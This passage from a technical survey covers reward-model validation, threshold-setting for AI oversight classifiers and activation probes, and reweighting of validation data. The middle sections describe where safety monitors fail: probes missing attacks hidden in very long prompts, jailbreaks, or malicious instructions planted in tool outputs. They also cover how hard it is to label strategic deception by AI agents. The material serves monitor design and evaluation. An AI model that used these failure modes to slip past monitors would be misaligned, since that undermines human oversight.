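The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and the best results with best-of-n sampling, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. The highest-scoring one improved it by 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved it by 6.1.

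The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends on which reward models are included. Calculated from the published scores, it is +0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. For the remaining 14, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results is +0.66. A benchmark can therefore help reject broken reward models but still rank the usable ones in the wrong order for PPO.

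Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share a lineage with the policy and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. The lineages in this experiment were closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are fine-tuned from the same base model. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap. In a separate test, reward models slightly favoured text from their own model family, but the experiments do not establish that this preference caused the poor training.

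The rule is still uncertain with one policy and three reward models of another lineage. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen-based reward model produced the best PPO result for a Mistral-based policy, but the differences between reward models were small.

Other benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. The correctness part of PPE ranked all three Llama-based reward models above the other 14, even though Frick and colleagues had designed PPE to reflect results after training. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's PPO runs, so their results do not show which reward models would have led to a fall in performance after that checkpoint.

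### When RewardBench 2 ranked reward models backwards

Shang and colleagues found a negative correlation in a larger set of policy-gradient experiments. They trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They optimised the policies with RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and a separate reward model supplied the gold reward.

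They measured each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on 500 of the training prompts, relabelling the responses in both sets with the gold reward. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the increase in gold reward, so the top scorer often produced a much smaller increase than the best reward model. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the increase better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Results were similar on another dataset, with another gold reward and with a GPT model judging the policies.

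They also tried an accuracy score that ignores errors that are harmless under their theory. Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.5, and the reward model gives 0.1 to the better response and 0.3 to the worse one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the adjusted score doesn't, because both rewards are below average and training will tend to make both responses rarer. This adjustment usually improved the prediction. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not help consistently.

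Shang and colleagues recommend validation prompts similar to the training prompts. Their comparison supports this but does not isolate the effect of prompts, because the RewardBench 2 items also had different responses, from different models, and more wrong responses per prompt.

### Whether the responses must come from the policy

Earlier results on exposure and best-of-n suggest that a validation set should contain the policy's own outputs. Wen and colleagues tested this by drawing all the responses from one model at a time. With responses from the policy itself, accuracy correlated at 0.64 with the best-of-n outcome, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for three other models. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the policy's own responses and 0.53 to 0.60 with the others. Resampling the responses moved each figure by about 0.04, and Wen and colleagues concluded that the policy's own responses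 may not be necessary.

Kim and colleagues also predicted $\gamma$ well without responses from either of their policies. But neither result shows that the source of the responses is unimportant for every reward model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, random label flips probably affected responses from all models in much the same way. A systematic error can appear in one model's responses but not another's, as in Gui and colleagues' programming tests. A varied pool of responses can be enough to rank reward models by general quality, but checking one reward model for use with one policy also requires that policy's outputs.

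In these studies, even the policy's own responses were sampled before optimisation. None of the four sets of experiments tested whether adding outputs from a partly optimised policy would improve the prediction.

The evidence for matching the prompts is stronger, especially for policy-gradient training. As Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword more of the validation prompts, the correlation between validation accuracy and PPO results kept falling, while the correlation with best-of-n results changed less. Matching the subject mattered more for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

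The choice of prompts also helps explain why the studies disagree. Wen and colleagues used the same prompts for validation and optimisation, and found a positive correlation between validation scores and results after PPO. Shang and colleagues found a negative correlation using RewardBench 2, whose prompts differ from those in training. Best-of-n seems less sensitive to such a mismatch, since RewardBench 2 scores predicted its results well on other benchmarks. However, the studies also differ in their reward models, policies and range of scores, so prompts cannot fully explain the disagreement.

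The strength of optimisation is the least studied of these factors. Best-of-16 and best-of-1,280 test different parts of a reward model's ranking, and a short PPO run with a KL penalty can end before the gold reward starts to fall. Wen and colleagues varied the strength of PPO by changing the KL penalty while keeping the reward models fixed, but their results were noisy. A correlation measured under weak optimisation is therefore little evidence that a validation set will predict the results of a much longer run.

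### Design rules the studies support

Validation prompts should come from the same source as the prompts used for optimisation, and developers should score the reward model separately on each subject. The better and worse responses to a prompt should be similar in length, format and style, so that quality is the main difference between them. Developers can easily check for a length bias by measuring how often the shorter response is the better one. If that share is far from half, a reward model could score well by length alone.

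Each validation prompt should have several responses from a varied set of models that includes the policy. This is also a good use of a fixed labelling budget for best-of-n, but for PPO the extra labels may be as useful on new prompts. A validation set for PPO should also include some pairs that compare an excellent response with a merely good one. Reporting both the strict and the average score requires no further labelling.

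The validation score is best used to reject bad reward models, after which the rest can be compared in short training runs with the intended policy and optimiser. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, a minimum score of 45 on RewardBench 2 would have removed the three deliberately bad reward models. Of the 14 left, the one that produced the best policy under PPO had the second-lowest score.

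## Setting thresholds for oversight classifiers when harm is rare and inputs change

Ranking outputs correctly is enough for best-of-n, but an oversight classifier also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which developers usually choose on the validation set. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare harm is, and it may differ between the validation set and real traffic.

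### Weighing false alarms against misses

A common method is to choose the threshold $\tau$ that minimises

$$w_F\, F(\tau) + w_M\, M(\tau),$$

where $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $M$ the miss rate on validation data. Kramár and colleagues set $w_F = 50$ for ordinary requests and $w_M = 5$. Raising the threshold then pays off if each percentage point of false alarms removed adds fewer than ten points of misses.

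These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate affects about 100,000 times as many requests as a 1% miss rate. At that frequency, the 10-to-1 ratio gives a missed attack about 10,000 times the weight of a false alarm.

The mix of easy and hard validation examples also moves the threshold. Suppose a classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for ordinary requests, 1.5 for harmless requests that resemble attacks, and 3 for attacks. The table shows the best threshold for three ways of treating the harmless examples.

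| Harmless validation examples | Threshold | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, attack-like | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only, weight 50 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 22% | 23% |
| Ordinary, weight 50, and attack-like, weight 2 | 2.40 | 0.8% | 18% | 27% |
| Equal numbers of both, pooled, weight 50 | 3.34 | 0.04% | 3.3% | 63% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Pooling the two kinds of harmless request nearly triples the misses, because the attack-like requests then count as if they made up half of all traffic. Kramár and colleagues give the attack-like requests a weight of 2 because they consider an occasional false alarm on them acceptable.

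A validation set with only easy cases hides how often a classifier flags harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. At the thresholds used for those sets, the probes wrongly flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 23–33%.

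Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not remove such an overlap. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about classifiers that abstain when unsure, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Better separation requires a score that orders the examples differently.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and a classifier catches a share $t$ of them and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are true is

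$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, would be only 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier's precision would be 99.9%.

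*SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision assuming that 1%, 5% or 10% of text is harmful. To keep the estimate cautious, it uses the lower confidence limit for the share of harm caught and the upper limit for the false-alarm rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half of the alarms to be true.

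Serious misbehaviour by AI agents may be rarer still. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did) from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 of them, or at most one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this is weak evidence about cases nobody noticed.

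Low precision matters less if an alarm only triggers a second check. Suppose a stronger classifier reviews the 10,090 alarms in the example, confirms 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but the second may well misclassify the same requests as the first.

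### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

If a classifier's true false-alarm rate were $\alpha$, the chance of no alarm on $m$ independent harmless examples would be $(1-\alpha)^m$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\alpha$, a developer needs enough examples to bring this chance down to 0.05:

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Certifying a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 harmless examples with no alarms. If one example triggers an alarm, the developer needs about 4,740 in total. Certifying the rate of 9 in a million from the previous example would take about 333,000 harmless examples with no alarms.

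The same formula applies when a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among the harmless examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) uses it to decide whether a dataset has enough harmless examples to set a threshold. A false-alarm budget of 10% requires at least 29 independent harmless examples, and a budget of 5% requires at least 59. With fewer, the method sets no threshold and the monitor abstains.

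Thresholds set from small samples are imprecise. If a developer aims for 1% false alarms by placing the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. Estimating the miss rate also takes many examples. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 known attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%.

These calculations assume a classifier fixed in advance. If a developer also uses the harmless examples to pick the best of many probes, the chosen probe's false-alarm rate will look lower than it is. Near-copies of one prompt also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

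### When real traffic differs from the validation set

Adding validation examples does not make a threshold more reliable if they come from a different source than the inputs the classifier will see in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged 12–27% of the users' prompts, depending on the language model it monitored. With 200 validation prompts, sampling noise could plausibly raise the true false-alarm rate to about 8%, so most of the excess over 5% came from the change of source.

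Setting thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target, but it also revealed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed despite a high AUROC. Changing the reference prompts to improve detection of one kind could worsen detection of another. An average catch rate can therefore hide very poor detection of some kinds of attack. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that updating the monitored model can also shift the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing AUROC.

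In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained and tested their probes on data from different sources. The probes read the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B and flag conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The six test datasets, mostly written by people, included medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to elicit harmful answers.

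The best type of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of these datasets. On the test portions, it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. At that false-alarm rate, if 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe this weak at low false-alarm rates should not act alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could serve as a first filter.

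Adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes substantially, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 such examples were used. A few real examples can therefore improve training, but far more are needed to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

The test was easier than real use because it excluded borderline conversations. GPT-4o rated how serious each conversation was from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 or labelled with low confidence. A deployed monitor has to handle these conversations too, and many of them could lie close to its threshold.

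### Nine kinds of error in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues designed their study to include the gap between validation and use. They measured nine kinds of error made by probes that read prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows which splits contained each kind of example.

| Examples | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
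| Harmless short requests about cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes |

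Even the ordinary short requests differed between splits. The training requests came from one Google product. The validation and test requests came from another, with only non-coding requests used for validation and only coding requests for testing. The researchers kept the distributions apart to avoid tuning thresholds to the kind of data used for the final measurement. As a side effect, the weight of 2 for attack-like harmless requests did not affect the threshold, because the validation set contained no such requests.

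The long prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and those with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, so most of the probes were trained without them.

In a long prompt, a few tokens barely affect the mean score. For example, 50 tokens that carry signs of an attack might be averaged with 900,000 that do not. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, but this may not be enough. Even if each of the 50 tokens has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they make up less than 1% of the total weight.

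A MultiMax probe takes the highest token score from each of several scoring heads and adds them up. This keeps harmless tokens from diluting the signal from harmful ones, but if an input has 900,000 harmless tokens, some are likely to score highly by chance. The rolling attention probe is a compromise that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

The table gives results on long prompts and the overall test error. The test error is a weighted average of the mean false-alarm rate on ordinary requests (weight 50), the mean false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity requests (weight 2) and the mean miss rate (weight 5).

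| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

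Applying the validation formula to the test results on short requests gives an error of 1.2% for the attention probe and 1.4% for the rolling attention probe. A developer comparing the two only on short requests would have picked the attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for further experiments after seeing the test results, so the test set partly served as a validation set for that decision.

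The classifiers' ranking also depends on the weight given to misses. An earlier version of the study used a weight of 1, which the researchers raised to 5 because miss rates were extremely high. At a weight of 1, the rolling attention probe had a lower test error (0.88%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.32%). But the probe's threshold was higher than at a weight of 5, and it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

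Combining the probe with the language model requires two thresholds. The probe alone classifies requests that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and requests in between go to the language model. One such combination had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars for most of the combinations overlapped.

### Seeds, error bars and automated search

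Kramár and colleagues measured how much they gained from choosing among their 100 seeds for each type of probe. The chosen seed's test error was lower than the median seed's by 0.8 percentage points on average across ten types, but by only 0.3 points for a typical type. For one type, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median. Architecture mattered far more, as the median seed of the best type had a test error nearly 4 points lower than that of the averaging probe.

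Choosing the best seed on the test set would have lowered the error by 2.1 points on average, so validation captured about a third of the apparent gain. Part of the rest is luck from picking the lowest of 100 test errors. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

The study's 95% error bars measure different things for different classifiers. For a probe, they show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 seeds and again chose the best on validation data. For a prompted language model, they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, about 0.35 points either way for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

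This second kind of uncertainty also applies to the probes, but their error bars leave it out. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling attention probe missed 7. With those counts, its 3.0% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6.1%.

When the seeds were resampled, the rolling attention probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of resamples. But in only 51% did it beat the probe designed by an automated search, so the study does not establish which of those two is better.

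That search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful programs found so far. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Test error fell by about half during the search, but by less than a third in the final comparison, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues think the search partly rewarded designs that happened to get good random seeds. They reduced this noise by running each design with several seeds.

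The feedback that guided the search also included some long prompts, which the main experiments reserved for testing. This gave the finished design an advantage on long attacks, of which it missed 4.8%. Kramár and colleagues retrained the design and found that it also did well on public datasets with another language model, which they take as evidence against serious contamination. But the ordinary attention probe did equally well on those datasets, so the result is weak evidence that the improvement on long prompts would carry over to new long prompts.

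### From scores to alarm policies

A monitor that checks an agent repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm rate as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step, and chooses the threshold to control that rate.

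Xueping Gao studied how monitors perform when developers must fix the threshold before testing. Gao set thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence, and required monitors to catch at least 80% of cases at both limits. No monitor met this standard in any of the four settings.

The first setting reused McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes task, and the second involved predicting whether a model would refuse a request. Monitors that combined a probe with information from the text had an AUROC of 0.957 in the first setting and 0.935 in the second. They caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% budget, and 74% and 78% at the 10% budget. Adding a probe to the text-based monitor raised the catch rate at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points in the first setting and 11 in the second.

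The third setting tested whether a monitor could predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. For the main monitors, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 19–20% on the test set. If the validation and test cases had come from the same distribution, an excess this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. In the fourth setting, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless examples were available for setting a threshold, so the monitors abstained.

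The test of planted instructions involved one 7-billion-parameter model and had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum set in advance. It also grouped ten attempts at each task, so the results do not directly apply to an agent that attempts each task once. The study gives clear examples of a high AUROC without a usable threshold, though it does not show how often monitors fail in general.

Training a classifier for the threshold it will use might help. In an exploratory test on refusals, a training objective that counted only performance at false-alarm rates up to 10% raised the catch rate at the 10% limit from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms there, although it lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered the catch rate from 72% to 57%.

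### Labelling intentional misalignment

All these calculations depend on correct labels. Experts can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, but whether an agent is intentionally misaligned also depends on what it knows and is trying to achieve. An agent that gives a wrong answer may be trying to mislead the user or may be mistaken, and the transcript could be identical in both cases.

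Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test detectors of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice produces falsehoods, but it may only have learned a reflex. Researchers can distinguish such a reflex from strategic deception by changing what the model believes about its listener and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

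Role-play makes labels uncertain in another way. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

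A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. They think the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case calling itself Qwen would be an honest mistake.

Deception is easier to label when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But if developers rely on these statements, they will label deception harmless whenever the model doesn't state its intention. A classifier that only recognises such statements could then get a perfect validation score. Developers could find more examples by looking for any statement the model believes to be false, but they would still need to know what the model believes. Detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but checking this also requires reliable examples of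 strategic deception.

Doubtful labels affect the choice of threshold as well as the measured accuracy. Suppose that 40 of 100 validation examples labelled deceptive are really role-play. A detector that caught every real case and ignored the role-play would appear to miss 40% of the deceptive examples. Lowering its threshold until it flagged the role-play would improve the validation score but cause false alarms on ordinary fiction.

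Labelling mistakes among the harmless examples can do even more damage at low false-alarm rates. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among 3,000 supposedly harmless transcripts, a single misaligned transcript mislabelled as harmless could determine the threshold, and the classifier would miss every case with the same score or a lower one. Rechecking the highest-scoring transcripts could find the mistake. But if reviewers tend to trust the classifier when a transcript is ambiguous, they will relabel some harmless transcripts as misaligned, and the measured false-alarm rate will be too low.

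## Sampling and reweighting validation examples for robustness

A validation set drawn from the initial policy has too few of the outputs that optimisation makes more common. Developers can partly correct for this by giving those outputs more weight or by labelling more of them. If they cannot predict how the outputs will change, they can choose the judge that does best on its weakest group of examples.

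### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates how often a judge would be wrong about the optimised policy's outputs, using labelled outputs from the initial policy. Each output gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the initial one. If $e_i$ is 1 when the judge is wrong about output $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

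$$\hat{e} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Bilevel methods learn their weights from validation labels, but these weights come directly from the two policies.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the share of answers that were lists rose from about 8% to roughly 50%. If nothing else changed, each list in the validation set would get a weight of 0.50/0.08 = 6.25, and every other answer would get 0.50/0.92 = 0.54. A judge that is wrong about 30% of lists and 5% of other answers would have an ordinary validation error of 7% but a weighted error of 17.5%.

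Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In the example with lists, 1,000 validation answers are worth about 294.

Best-of-n needs no output probabilities, because the weight of an output at score quantile $u$ is simply the winner's density there, $n u^{n-1}$. The weights average 1, and their squares average

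$$\int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\, du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

so the effective share of the validation set is $(2n-1)/n^2$. A thousand outputs are worth about 121 at $n = 16$, 31 at $n = 64$ and 2 at $n = 1{,}000$. With 31 effective examples, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

Reweighting can shrink the effective sample size far more in reinforcement learning, because evaluating the ideal policy under a KL penalty requires exponential weights, as *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. For any policy, the average squared weight is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$, so the effective share of the sample is at most $e^{-D_{\text{KL}}}$. At a KL divergence of 5, a thousand outputs give an effective sample size of at most 7. At a divergence of 20, the effective share is at most two in a billion.

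The effective sample size can also be high when the validation set contains none of the outputs that matter, because it is calculated only from the weights of outputs in the set. A simple check is the average of the weights, which should be close to 1. If the average is 0.1, the set probably covers only about a tenth of what the optimised policy writes.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used importance weights to retrain a reward model during optimisation without new labels. Each comparison's weight was the product of the probability ratios of its two responses. They proved that with unlimited data this gives the best available reward model for the current policy, but their bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. They raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable,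 so a comparison that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more than one whose probability had not changed.

On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting method won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, as scored by a gold reward model, against 62.9% with ordinary PPO. However, the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a separate run, the win rates were 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with the new penalty and 71.7% for the full method. The new penalty alone therefore produced about two thirds of the gain, though this comparison used a single random seed.

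Weighting works much better when developers can choose where to sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a distribution in which rare harmful outputs were more common, then corrected for the difference. This let them estimate the rates of those outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

### Labelling more of the high-scoring outputs

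For best-of-n, the new labels should come from the judge's high-scoring outputs. Scoring takes little compute, so a developer can draw 64 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and label only the highest-scoring output for each prompt. All 1,000 labels then count fully when validating the judge for best-of-64, but they are less useful for other values of n.

Stratified sampling is more flexible. The developer scores a large pool of outputs, divides it into bands of scores called strata, and labels a random sample from each. If $\bar e_h$ is the share of bad outputs found in stratum $h$, the estimate for the whole target population is

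$$\hat{e} = \sum_h a_h \bar e_h,$$

where $a_h$ is the stratum's share of that population. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, use this estimator for average human ratings, with $a_h$ equal to the stratum's share of the pool. For best-of-n, a stratum between quantiles $l$ and $u$ has the share $u^n - l^n$ instead.

In the invented example below, a developer labels 1,000 outputs, half of them from the top 1% of scores. The last four columns give each stratum's share of the target population.

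| Score band | Labels | Bad outputs | Random output | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 200 | 40% | 0.900 | 0.185 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 300 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.666 | 0.524 | 0.076 |
| Top 1% | 500 | 30% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.474 | 0.924 |
| Estimated share of bad outputs | | | 37% | 19% | 20% | 28% |

The same labels therefore show that 16 samples help and that 256 are too many. Without weights, the estimate would be 26%, which does not apply to any of these cases. The standard error for best-of-64 is 1.3 points. If the 1,000 labels were on random outputs, only about ten would fall in the top 1% and the standard error would be 7 points. Matching the precision of the stratified design would then take about 28,000 labels. The calculation assumes that the share of bad outputs is constant within each stratum. Larger numbers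 of samples would need a narrower top stratum.

The labelled outputs must be a random sample of their stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which stratifies outputs by a model's reported confidence, points out that labels alone establish very little about the unlabelled outputs. If a developer labels 1,000 of 100,000 outputs and 900 are correct, the accuracy of the whole pool could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%, though the extremes are implausible if the 1,000 were chosen at random.

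Some studies stratify their validation samples without reweighting the results to match the original distribution. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges on 135 items per score, taking 15 from each of nine models and spreading them evenly over the judge's score levels. This covers borderline cases well, but the paper acknowledges that the resulting figures do not measure average agreement on the benchmark.

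How to divide the labels between strata is less clear. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where a judge predicts human ratings well, and finds the largest savings when the judge's reliability varies widely. But Liu, Zou and colleagues found that unequal allocation could increase the error if people's ratings varied even where the automatic scores were confident. They recommend starting with ten score bands and labelling examples from each in proportion to its size. In their main tests, also using the automatic scores to correct the estimate lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

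Validating a judge that will be optimised against requires many labels on its most confident approvals, even if it has been reliable there so far, because an undiscovered error among them would do the most harm. Sampling advice meant for estimating an average over a fixed pool does not address this risk.

### Choosing a judge by its worst group

Suppose judge A has an average accuracy of 92% but only 60% on its worst group of examples, such as long answers with citations. Judge B averages 89%, with 84% on its worst group. Selecting by average accuracy would favour A. If the same group is the worst for both judges and makes up 5% of the validation set, B becomes more accurate overall once that group exceeds about 16% of the policy's outputs. At 50%, B's accuracy is 87% and A's is 77%.

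Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, so a developer can use it without knowing which group the policy will favour. The bound holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

The minimum of several noisy estimates is biased downwards. If a judge has a true accuracy of 90% on each of ten groups and the validation set has 50 examples per group, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 83%, so a developer could reject a sound judge for a weakness it does not have. Fifty examples per group are enough to separate judge A from judge B, whose worst groups differ by 24 points, but not to separate judges at 84% and 80%. A developer needs about 280 examples per group to have 95% confidence that all ten estimates are within 5 points of the true accuracies. Finding the lowest group on one half of the data and measuring it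 again on the other half removes the bias and requires fewer examples.

Groups can also disagree about which candidate is better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that, for the five pairs of language models with the most disagreement on the LMArena leaderboard, preferences reversed between groups in 42–47% of cases, usually between English and non-English prompts.

### Training for the worst group

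Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained classifiers directly for the worst group by solving

$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and trains on the weighted loss.

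In one dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs, most birds appeared on matching backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training reached 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% on the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. Giving rare groups more weight in advance worked nearly as well on this dataset, with 88.0% on the worst group, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on a language task.

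Group DRO also needed strong regularisation or early stopping. Without either, the networks fitted almost every training example, so no group had a high training loss and the method had little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) later found that worst-group accuracy often peaks early in training and then falls, which makes the choice of checkpoint important.

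Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that the rule for choosing a model could matter more than the training method. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image collections, testing each network on a domain, such as sketches, that was missing from its training data. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when they chose models using validation images from the training domains. It averaged 63.8% when they held out each training domain in turn and chose models by their performance on the held-out domains, and 68.9% when they used validation images from the test domain. Under each rule, no other method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

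Most of that 5-point range comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the relation between colour and label changes between domains. Without it, ordinary training averages 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7% under the three rules, a range of 2 points. Even so, leaving out one domain at a time did not choose better models than using an ordinary validation set.

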